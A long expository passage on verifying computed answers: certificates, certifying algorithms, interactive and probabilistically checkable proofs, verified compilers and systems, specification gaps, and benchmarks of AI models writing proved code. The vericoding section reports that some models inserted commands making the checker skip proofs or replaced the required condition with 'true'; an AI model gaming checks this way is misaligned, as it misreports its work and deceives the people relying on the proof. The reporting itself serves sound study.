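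The test based on Fermat's theorem checks only the last row of this table, and 2,701 = 37 × 73 passes it with base 2. But 2,701 fails Pratt's version with every base, because the powers of the base would have to produce 2,700 different remainders, and only 2,592 of the numbers below 2,701 share no factor with it.

The checker must also confirm that 2, 3 and 5 are prime. If a dishonest generator presented 30 as 2 × 15 and called 15 prime, the checker would test only 3^15 and 3^2 and could miss d = 10 or d = 6. The complete certificate therefore includes smaller certificates of the same form for 3 and 5, which both use base 2 and rely on 2 being prime. The whole proof for 31 has 14 lines in Pratt's formal system. Pratt showed that a prime p never needs more than 4 log₂ p lines, which is 19 for 31. For a prime of 300 digits, the limit is about 4,000 lines, and checking them takes at most about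 six million multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. *Pratt Certificate*, an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a library of proofs for Isabelle, has since formalized the soundness and completeness of his system and a bound on the certificate's size.

Finding a Pratt certificate for a prime p can be much harder than checking it, because finding one requires factoring p − 1. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a test that decides primality in polynomial time without a certificate. According to Wikipedia, their test takes more computation in practice than checking a Pratt certificate.

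Pratt's result put primality in both NP and co-NP, since Cole's kind of certificate already covered composite numbers. In 1975 the only other problem Pratt knew of in both classes that might lie outside P was recognizing the optimal solution of a linear program. Both problems turned out to be in P, but factoring, posed as the question of whether N has a factor between 2 and some limit k, may not be. A factor in that range certifies a "yes", while the complete factorization of N, with a Pratt certificate for each prime, certifies a "no" by showing that the smallest factor exceeds k. These certificates are short, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

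### Certificates that nothing better exists

A linear program asks for the largest value of a sum such as 3x + 4y when x and y have to satisfy inequalities of the same simple kind. Suppose a bakery earns 3 euros on each loaf and 4 on each cake. A loaf takes one hour of oven time and a cake takes two, and each uses one kilogram of flour. With 10 hours and 7 kilograms available, the bakery wants to maximize 3x + 4y subject to

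x + 2y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 7, with x and y at least 0.

Baking 4 loaves and 3 cakes uses up both supplies and earns 24 euros. To show that no plan earns more, one could examine the alternatives, but it is enough to supply the numbers 1 and 2. Take the first inequality once and the second twice, and add them:

(x + 2y) + 2(x + y) = 3x + 4y ≤ 10 + 2 × 7 = 24.

Every permitted plan therefore earns at most 24 euros, including plans with fractions of a cake. The multipliers 1 and 2 solve a second linear program, called the dual. Any solution of the dual gives an upper limit on the value of the original. This fact is called weak duality, and its proof is the same addition with more variables. Strong duality is the harder theorem that, whenever both programs have solutions, some solution of the original reaches the limit given by some solution of the dual. Checking the bakery's certificate requires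 only weak duality, but the software's designer needs strong duality to know that a certificate will always exist.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) collects many certificates with this division between an easy half and a hard half, some of them very old. For example, Euclid's algorithm finds that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21 is 3, and an extended version also returns the equation 3 = 3 × 21 − 2 × 30. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must divide the right-hand side, so it divides 3 and cannot be larger than 3.

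Duality also helps check commercial solvers for linear programs, which are fast but calculate with rounded numbers and sometimes get the wrong answer. McConnell and colleagues describe a method where the solver reports only which inequalities and variables determine its solution. A second program uses exact fractions to recompute that solution and its dual, and accepts the answer if both satisfy their constraints. Hales's team used optimization software in a similar way for the Kepler conjecture.

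Combining such limits can also certify answers to NP-complete problems, although the certificates may be extremely long. McConnell and colleagues cite a shortest round trip through 85,900 cities, which a heuristic program had found without guaranteeing that it was the shortest. David Applegate and colleagues divided all possible trips into groups and calculated a lower limit on the length of the trips in each group. None of these limits was below the length of the trip already found, so no trip could be shorter.

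### LEDA and programs that return witnesses

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began building LEDA, a library of programs for problems about graphs and geometry, in 1989. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and it is planar if one can draw it on paper without edges crossing. In 1991 LEDA gained a planarity test. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the test had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. They took some days to find the bug. The algorithm was well known and had been proved correct, but the programmer had made a mistake in implementing it.

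The program had already returned an embedding, a description of the drawing, whenever it answered "planar". It gave no evidence for the answer "non-planar", which users had accepted partly because of the algorithm's good reputation. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove each answer in a form its user can easily check. An algorithm that does this is called a certifying algorithm, and its certificates are often called witnesses. In his slides *Certifying Algorithms*, which share the survey's title, Mehlhorn says that he did not invent the idea, but that he and Näher were the first to make it the design principle of a large library.

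For non-planar graphs they used a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski. Every non-planar graph contains one of two small graphs, possibly with extra points along the edges. In K5, five points are all joined to one another, and in K3,3, each of three points is joined to each of three others. To trust this witness, a user has to understand only why neither of them is planar. Euler's formula says that a connected drawing without crossings satisfies

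points + regions = edges + 2,

where the area outside the drawing counts as a region. K5 has 5 points and 10 edges, so it would need 7 regions. Each region has at least three edges around it, and each edge borders at most two regions, so ten edges can enclose at most 20/3 regions, which means no more than 6. K3,3 would need 5 regions, but each would have at least four edges around it, so its nine edges allow only 4.

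Mehlhorn and Näher's program first found these subgraphs by going through the edges one by one and deleting each edge whose removal left the graph non-planar. It ran the planarity test for every edge, so a bug in the test could produce a wrong subgraph, but the checker would then reject it. The method was slow, and they later developed a faster one. The final planarity program has about 900 lines, while its two checkers, one for each answer, have 35 and 95.

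An even simpler example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, which means that two colours are enough for its points if the ends of every edge must differ. The witness for "yes" is a colouring. For "no" it is an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of edges, like the ring of states around Nevada. Colours have to alternate along the route, so an odd cycle returns to its starting point with the wrong colour. McConnell and colleagues show how little an ordinary program has to change to find one. For a connected graph, it works like this:

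1. Colour one point red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on, recording where each point got its colour.
2. Look at every edge. If the two ends always differ, return the colouring.
3. If some edge joins two points of the same colour, follow the recorded links back from both until they meet. The two trails have lengths that are both even or both odd, so adding the edge closes an odd cycle.

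A complete log of a program's run is easy to produce but makes a poor witness. A checker could replay the log to confirm that each step followed the program's instructions, but the user would still have to establish that the program is correct. A checker could also ignore the witness and solve the whole problem again. McConnell and colleagues therefore require that checking a witness be simple and that the proof that a valid witness guarantees a correct answer be simple too. They admit that simplicity is partly a matter of taste.

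A log of a program's run becomes an acceptable witness when combined with the program's text and a formal proof that the program is correct. A proof checker confirms the proof and an interpreter replays the log, which together establish that the answer is correct. McConnell and colleagues conclude that every deterministic program that must handle every input has a certifying version, as long as someone has formally proved the program correct. They call the construction impractical, since people want certifying algorithms mainly when such a proof is not feasible. They also rejected some colleagues' suggestion to limit witnesses to polynomial length, because only problems in both NP and co-NP could then have certifying algorithms.

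A witness has to be checked against the original input. A sorting program may return a sorted list that has lost some of the entries, so the checker needs its own copy of the original. Other errors come from unstated assumptions. A program can prove that a number is not in a sorted list by pointing to two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger. This proves nothing if the list is out of order, and checking the order of a long list takes far longer than the search did. Writing checkers also exposed assumptions in LEDA's specifications. One early program worked only if every point in the graph had at least one edge, a condition nobody had written down.

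### Random questions

Casting out nines fails against a forger because the forger knows in advance that the checker will divide by 9. Suppose the checker instead waits until it has received Cole's two factors, then picks one of the 586,081 seven-digit primes at random and tests whether the factors' product and 2^67 − 1 leave the same remainder when divided by that prime. If the product is wrong, it differs from 2^67 − 1 by a number of at most 21 digits, which has at most three seven-digit prime factors. A false pair of factors therefore passes with a probability of at most 3 in 586,081, or about 1 in 195,000, however the forger chose it. Repeating the test with new random primes makes the probability as small as desired, but never zero.

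Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, built a theory of checking around random questions, which they had first presented in 1989. They wanted to check programs that return an answer and no witness, so their checker may question the program about other inputs. Suppose program P claims to calculate a function f, and its answer on input x is in doubt. The checker must satisfy two conditions:

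- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker rejects with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either.

Their best-known example concerns graph isomorphism. Two graphs G and H are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is a certificate for "yes", but nobody knows a short certificate that always works for "no". Suppose P says that G and H are not isomorphic. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, renames its points at random and asks P whether the result is isomorphic to G. If P is right, it answers "yes" when the checker chose G and "no" when it chose H. But if G and H are isomorphic, a randomly renamed copy of G looks exactly like a randomly renamed copy of H, so P can match the coin only by guessing, which works half of the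 time. The chance of matching it twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow a checker to be any program that runs in polynomial time, yet assume that the checker is correct. They prefer to make the checked program do more work so that its checker can be short. Questioning the checked program, P, has the advantage of working where nobody knows a witness, but P must be available to answer. Blum and Kannan also assume that P is a fixed program whose answer to one question does not depend on earlier ones.

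### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

The coin-tossing test also works if a person of unlimited skill answers the questions and adapts each answer to the earlier exchanges. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe program checking as an application of interactive proofs, which two groups had introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a generator with unlimited computing power (usually called the prover) exchanges messages with a checker (the verifier) that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. Under the definition in the lecture notes *permanent and interactive proofs*, some generator must make the checker accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no generator may make it accept a false claim with probability above 1/3. Running the protocol many times and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error extremely unlikely.

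An NP certificate is an interactive proof with a single message, as the lecture notes *Theory of Computing* (2026) explain. More messages help only if the checker makes random choices. Otherwise the generator can predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate. The notes *zero-knowledge interactive proofs* attribute the extra power of interactive proofs to the checker's randomness.

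Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how much power this adds by devising the sum-check protocol, which lets a checker confirm the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them. The protocol can confirm how many assignments of true and false satisfy a formula. If the count is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable, which is a typical example of a claim with no known short certificate.

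Take the formula "(a or b) and c", which three of the eight possible assignments satisfy. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the polynomial

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab) × c

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the count is the sum of g over all eight assignments. The protocol calculates with remainders modulo a prime q, here 101, and also uses values of a, b and c other than 0 and 1. These have no logical meaning, but the polynomial is still defined there.

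In the first round the generator claims a total C and sends a polynomial s(a), which should be the sum of g over the four choices of b and c, with a left open. The checker confirms that the degree of s is at most the degree of g in a, here 1, and that s(0) + s(1) = C. It then picks a random r from 0 to 100 and sends it to the generator, which must prove that s(r) is the right sum when a = r. This new claim has the same form as the old one but one fewer variable.

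An honest generator claims 3 and sends s(a) = a + 1, which passes because s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. If a dishonest generator claims 5, the true polynomial would fail the test, so the generator has to send another, such as s(a) = 3a + 1, which passes because 1 + 4 = 5. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, here a = 0. If the checker picks r = 10, the generator has to justify the value 31, although the true sum is 11. Each later round gives the generator another small chance to avoid detection. Once all three variables have random values, the checker calculates g itself and compares the result with the generator's last claimed value.

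Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/q in each round. With n variables the total error is at most nd/q, which is 3/101 in the example. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations, the degree in any one variable is at most 400. If q exceeds 2^100, a count above zero cannot be zero modulo q, and the error is at most 40,000/2^100, or about 3 in 10^26. The checker reads about 40,000 coefficients instead of trying all 2^100 assignments. But the first polynomial alone is a sum over 2^99 assignments, and nobody knows how an honest generator could calculate it in reasonable time for every such formula.

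In 1990 Adi Shamir extended the protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and co-NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. It is easy to show that PSPACE contains IP, because a program can try every possible sequence of messages, reusing the same memory, to work out the generator's best chance of convincing the checker. To show that IP contains PSPACE, Shamir applied sum-check to formulas that alternate "for every" with "there exists", as a statement about a winning strategy does. The idea of a weak checker questioning far more powerful generators later inspired proposals for debate between AI systems.

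Such a conversation convinces only those who know that the checker chose its questions at random after receiving each message. If the generator had known in advance that r would be 10, it could have sent s(a) = 70a + 18. This polynomial passes the first test because s(0) + s(1) = 18 + 88 = 106, which leaves remainder 5 modulo 101. At a = 10 it equals 718, which leaves remainder 11, the correct value. The generator could then answer every later question honestly, and the checker would accept the false total of 5. Because the transcript would look normal, a later reader cannot recheck an interactive proof from its transcript alone, the way Cole's audience could have rechecked his two factors at home.

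### Checking a few bits of a proof

The next major result, the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, returned to written proofs. Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and several colleagues completed its proof in 1992. The theorem states that the certificate for any problem in NP can be rewritten so that a random check of a constant number of bits is enough, however long the certificate is. Ordinary written proofs generally lack this property. Van Benthem Jutting's translation of Landau's book has 13,433 lines, and one false line could invalidate its conclusions, but a reader who checked ten lines at random would find a single error less than once in a thousand attempts.

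The theorem has an equivalent version about formulas. A fast procedure turns any formula F into a formula F′ made of clauses with three variables each. If F is satisfiable, so is F′. If F is not satisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the clauses of F′, where ε is a positive number that is the same for all formulas. The new certificate is an assignment that satisfies F′. The checker picks a clause at random, reads the three bits it mentions and checks whether they satisfy it. If ε were 1 percent, a false certificate would pass 1,000 of these checks about 4 times in 100,000. The checker would have read 3,000 bits of the certificate, whether the certificate had a million bits or a trillion, although the checker still has to read the original formula in full.

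The certificate must be fixed before the checker chooses which bits to read. Otherwise, a generator that supplied bits on request could satisfy each clause separately, giving the same variable the value 1 in one answer and 0 in another. The full certificate may be far too long to send, so the checker needs another way to ensure that the generator doesn't change it.

Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) solves both problems with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two texts that produce the same string. The generator hashes its long certificate piece by piece into one short string, then hashes that string again to determine which bits to reveal. This second hash replaces the checker's coins, so nobody has to ask questions. The generator sends the short string, the selected bits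 and enough intermediate hashes to show that these bits belong to the certificate. Anyone can check this record later, just as anyone can check Cole's factors.

A dishonest generator can keep altering its false certificate and hashing it again until the selected places look right, just as a program can submit random factors until one passes the remainder check. False certificates that the checker would accept do exist, so the protocol has to select enough bits that finding one is expected to take more computation than anyone has. *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows that every computation has a short certificate of this kind, given either a new complexity assumption or a "random oracle", an idealized hash function whose outputs are truly random. Shamir's theorem needs no such assumption and holds against a generator with unlimited computing power.

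## Verified software and what its specifications leave out, 1996–2026

A computer often has to run programs from people its owner has no reason to trust. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the supplier of such a program also send a formal proof that it is safe to run. They called the combination proof-carrying code. The host computer checks the proof before running the program, so its owner doesn't need to know anything about the supplier.

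### Programs that arrive with a proof

Necula and Lee tried the idea on packet filters, small programs that choose which network messages (packets) an application receives. Filters run fastest inside the operating system, where one stray memory access can crash the whole machine. The existing defences slowed them down, for example by interpreting the filter's instructions one at a time or by inserting a check before each memory access. With proof-carrying code, the host does all its checking before the program starts:

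1. The host publishes a safety policy, with rules such as "read only bytes inside the packet".
2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host goes through the program and works out a statement that must be true if the program is to be safe. This is the proof obligation.
4. The host checks that the proof proves this statement. If it does, the host runs the program at full speed, and otherwise it refuses.

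Suppose a filter tests whether a packet has more than 23 bytes and, if so, reads byte 23, counting from 0. With n for the length of the packet, the host derives the obligation

for every n, if n > 23 then 0 ≤ 23 < n,

which is easy to prove. If the supplier forgets the test, the host derives "for every n, 0 ≤ 23 < n". This is false for a packet of ten bytes, so it has no valid proof.

The host derives the statement to be proved from the code it receives, so the supplier can't choose it. This also protects against tampering. If someone alters the program in transit, the host derives a new statement, and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too, so the host doesn't need a signature to show where the program came from.

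Necula and Lee wrote several packet filters by hand in DEC Alpha machine language. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with three existing methods. The programs were small and written by experts, and the policy covered only safety, so a filter that threw away every packet would pass.

The host still has to trust its own policy and checking software. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to make this trusted base as small as possible. Their system has 2,668 trusted lines of code, compared with 36,000 in SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system, and between 50,000 and 200,000 in ordinary systems for running Java programs.

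They saved many lines by doing without a program that derives obligations. Instead they described the Sparc processor in logic, as a relation between each state of its registers and memory and the next state. An instruction that breaks the policy, such as a read from a forbidden address, has no next state. A program p is then safe if, wherever the host loads it and whatever else is in memory, every state that the processor can reach from the start of p has a next state. For a program consisting of the numbers 8420, 2837, 2938 and 2384, the obligation is simply

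safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384).

The description covers only part of the Sparc's instruction set. Any instruction it leaves out counts as illegal, so an omission may inconvenience a supplier but can't endanger the host.

Of the 2,668 trusted lines, 803 are the C program that checks proofs, and more than half of those are a parser. The parser lets people read the definitions, which would otherwise expand into 22,270 numbered entries that nobody could inspect. The other 1,865 lines are the logic, the description of the processor and the definition of safety. So even in a system designed around a minimal checker, most of what the user has to trust is the statement and its definitions, which Pollack said someone has to read however short the checker is.

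### Checking each output or proving the program once

A bug in a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, can turn a correct program into a faulty one. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate program compares the source with the machine code after each compilation and tries to prove that they behave the same way. The compiler itself doesn't have to be trusted, so its developers can change it freely. However, no method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so a validator will sometimes reject a correct translation.

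The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler written mostly in Coq. They proved that when CompCert translates a program whose meaning the C language defines, the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. Users don't have to check each translation, but the developers have to repair the proof whenever they change the compiler.

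CompCert also checks outputs where that is easier than proving the code that produces them. To decide which variables can share one of the processor's registers, it colours a graph in which edges join variables that are in use at the same time. Unproved code searches for a colouring, and a small proved checker confirms that the colouring is valid.

The best-known operating-system kernel with such a proof is seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 a group in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed an Isabelle proof, about 200,000 lines long, that the C code meets its specification. They assumed the C compiler was correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed this assumption by translation validation, comparing the machine code from an ordinary compiler with the verified C code.

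### Random tests of compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ten unverified compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a number calculated from the final values of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the printed numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which.

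Comparing compilers' results works only if each test program has exactly one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as letting a signed number grow too large, after which a compiler may produce anything. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines are there to avoid these cases while still producing complicated programs. A mistake shared by all the compilers would go unnoticed, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

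"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

CompCert was no exception at first. One of the programs it mistranslated contained this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
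  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `(1 && x)` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not cover at the time. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to this kind of number conversion, partly because of these reports.

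Two more bugs came from the description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but the description omitted this limit. In this case the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the number, so no faulty program resulted.

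Csmith found many bugs in the other compilers' middle ends, which rearrange programs to make them faster. It found none in CompCert's middle end, which the proof covers. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had produced no further mistranslations in CompCert's development version. Csmith's test programs contained no recursion, text strings or fractional numbers, but it tested all the compilers with the same kinds of program, so the contrast is strong evidence that the proof made a difference.

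### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives when one of them crashes. The servers follow a protocol to agree on the order of requests, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, simulated faulty networks and disks, and tried bugs known from other systems. They found 16 bugs:

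| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code for communication | 5 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request |
| Unproved code for disk storage | 3 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Limits on memory and message size | 3 | A server that had missed 500,000 requests could make the lead server crash |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
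| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |

Eleven of the bugs, the first three rows, were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the operating system. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. One crash happened inside code that Coq had generated from a proved function, which called itself once for each missing request and ran out of memory. The proof remained valid because, in its logic, a function can call itself any number of times.

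The bugs in the verification tools undermined the proofs, though they did not make any server misbehave. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the prover's report, which gave the number of errors found. If the prover crashed, this number was zero and the crash appeared in a second message, so the tool would accept any program, even one containing the claim "false". Fonseca and colleagues noticed because the copy of the prover supplied with IronFleet came with the wrong libraries and crashed every time. Neither fault was in the part of the software that reasons about proofs, so users can't judge a trusted base by the size of its kernel alone.

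None of the 16 bugs was a mistake in a protocol, although Fonseca and colleagues had searched specifically for protocol bugs. They counted 12 such bugs in one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Their explanation for finding none in the verified systems is that a proved component can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first.

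### A true theorem about the wrong property

The bug reported in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require servers to recognize duplicate messages. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and if the message is a request to add 1 to a counter, a server that does not recognize the copy will add 2. IronFleet's servers did recognize copies, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, since an application could filter out copies itself. They added a comment to the code to warn readers.

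A specification gap is a property that matters in use but is missing from the specification that was proved. A sorting function makes a simple example. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in order:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this. The empty list has no positions, so no pair of entries can be out of order. The proof is one line long, and any sound checker will accept it. The missing condition is that the output must contain the same entries as the input:

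for every value v, v occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

For the input [3, 1, 3], the two conditions together allow only [1, 3, 3]. Weaker conditions would also allow wrong outputs, such as [0, 0, 0] if the output only has to have the same length as the input, or [1, 3] if it only has to contain the same values.

Even the two correct conditions do not limit how long the function may take. A program could satisfy them by trying every possible order until it found a sorted one, which could take more than 2 × 10^18 attempts for a list of 20 entries. Whether this is a gap in the specification depends on what the user needs.

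A proof checker can't detect a specification gap, because the theorem it accepts is true. People can look for gaps by testing the specification, for example by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this by disabling random pieces of a program. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet, although for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average. They also proved from IronFleet's specification that its example counter could reach any value after a single request, which makes the omission obvious.

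Another method is to collect wrong outputs and confirm that the specification excludes them. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, do this for a function that removes the entry at position k from a list. Their specification has three conditions: the result is one entry shorter, the entries before position k are unchanged, and the later entries have each moved one place to the left. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, counting from 0, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each of the following wrong answers violates exactly one condition, so dropping any condition would let one of them through:

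- [1, 2, 4] is too short.
- [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an entry before position 2.
- [1, 2, 4, 4] has the wrong entry at the end.

Such tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to include. A reader still has to compare the specification with what people want from the program.

### A compression library written by AI agents

By 2026 AI models could write proved programs of useful size. A group of ten AI agents, working autonomously, produced lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, together with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

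decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Two functions that returned the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it doesn't guarantee that the library compresses anything or that other programs can read its files. The library's other proofs cover parts of the compression format. The theorem also covers only data that the library itself has compressed, whereas an attacker can send lean-zip any file.

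The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how, in April 2026, its author set another AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to attack lean-zip. He had removed all theorems and documentation, in case signs that the code was verified made the agent give up. The agent mainly used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours it made 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but two faults elsewhere.

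The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved nothing. Each archive lists a size for its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the actual length of the file. A 156-byte file that listed a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and stop. Anyone who can send files to a service that uses this code could use such a file to shut it down in a denial-of-service attack.

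The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n, and the processor calculates this sum modulo 2^64. If the size given in a file is the largest possible, n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers often use such overflows to take control of a program. When the post appeared, every version of Lean 4 had this fault and a fix was pending.

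Checking the claimed size in the archive reader would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip, though other Lean programs could still have triggered the second. The post compares the result to Csmith's because the bugs lay outside the proved code in both cases. The evidence for the proofs is weaker for lean-zip. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the absence of such errors is partly due to the language. Fuzzing is also good at finding crashes but may miss wrong answers that don't cause one.

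### Measuring models that write code with proofs

An AI model can fail at verified programming in two ways. It may be unable to prove that its code meets the specification, in which case the checker rejects the proof and the user finds out. Or it may write a specification that does not express what the user wanted. The checker may then accept everything, and if that discourages further testing, the user is worse off than with no proof at all.

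In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured the first ability by giving nine language models thousands of formal specifications and asking for code and proofs. One task is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits. The specification requires the result to consist of zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values, but it leaves the method to the model. On most tasks each model had five attempts and saw the checker's error messages after each one. Of the tasks in the language Dafny, 82 percent were solved by at least one model, compared with 44 percent in Verus, which is for programs written in Rust, and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 percent, respectively.

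Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply the proof itself. The easier languages therefore have a larger trusted base, which includes the solver and the software around it. Fonseca and colleagues found faults in software of this kind among the tools used for IronFleet, which was written in Dafny.

Some models also inserted a command that makes the checker skip a proof, or replaced the condition they had to prove with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked this by rejecting such commands and keeping the specification where the model could not change it. In Necula and Lee's system, the host likewise controlled the statement to be proved.

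These scores are for models from 2025, and progress has been fast. On an older set of Dafny tasks, in which the program already exists and the model only adds the hints the solver needs, the best score for a single model rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in 2025. Lean proofs were harder. Ye and colleagues found that, with one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of their 189 tasks but a successful proof for only 4.9 percent. Less than a year later, agents with many attempts had written and proved lean-zip. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a specialized system, Goedel-Code-Prover, reached 54.0 percent on the correctness proofs of another Lean benchmark, CLEVER, where general reasoning models reached at most 23.6 percent. People had already confirmed that the code was correct, so these figures measure only the ability to find a proof.

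Fewer benchmarks test whether a model can write a faithful specification. Ye and colleagues gave models a description in English and compared the resulting formal specification with one written and reviewed by people. The model's specification had to exclude wrong outputs without excluding any right ones. o3 managed this for 52.3 percent of the tasks, about ten times its success rate for proofs. Failures here are more dangerous, however, because a proof checker does not detect them. The score is also less certain than a proof score. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, the benchmark first has an AI prover compare the two specifications, but the prover can rarely decide whether they match, and the verdict then depends on tests.

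Specifications by experts have gaps too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions, five for each language and source of tasks. In about 9 percent the specification was too weak, and in another 15 percent an AI model had translated it badly from a different language. The models had solved the tasks as written, sometimes with trivial programs. If the sample is typical, the models proved something other than what the task's author had intended in about a quarter of their successes. A similar problem affects formal statements in mathematics.

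The benchmark *CLEVER* (2025) sets a stricter test for specifications. Each of its 161 programming problems has a human-written reference specification that can't be executed, so a model can't copy it as the program. A model that writes its own specification must also prove in Lean that it is equivalent to the hidden reference. The proof shows that the two agree, but not that the reference is right. If the reference has a gap, a model that writes a specification without the gap fails.

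## SAT solvers that log their proofs, 2003–2026

If the automatic solver behind Dafny and Verus logged a proof that a small program could check, users of these languages would no longer have to trust the solver. Researchers have taken this idea furthest with solvers for SAT, the problem that Cook proved NP-complete in 1971.

A SAT solver looks for an assignment of true and false that satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. This formula has four clauses:

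(a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

No assignment satisfies the formula. If a is false, the first two clauses require b to be both true and false. If a is true, the last two require c to be both true and false.

Engineers use SAT solvers to look for faults in chips and programs. They write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the design can break some rule, so "unsatisfiable" means the design can't break it. If the solver answers "satisfiable", the assignment it found is the certificate, and a checker only has to find a true literal in each clause. The answer "unsatisfiable" needs a proof, which must be very long for some formulas if NP ≠ co-NP.

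### Wrong answers from leading solvers

At the 2009 SAT Competition, a regular contest for solvers, the organizers checked every satisfying assignment but accepted an answer of "unsatisfiable" unless another solver found a satisfying assignment for the same formula. Their results page, *SAT 2009 Competition*, carries the warning "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable."

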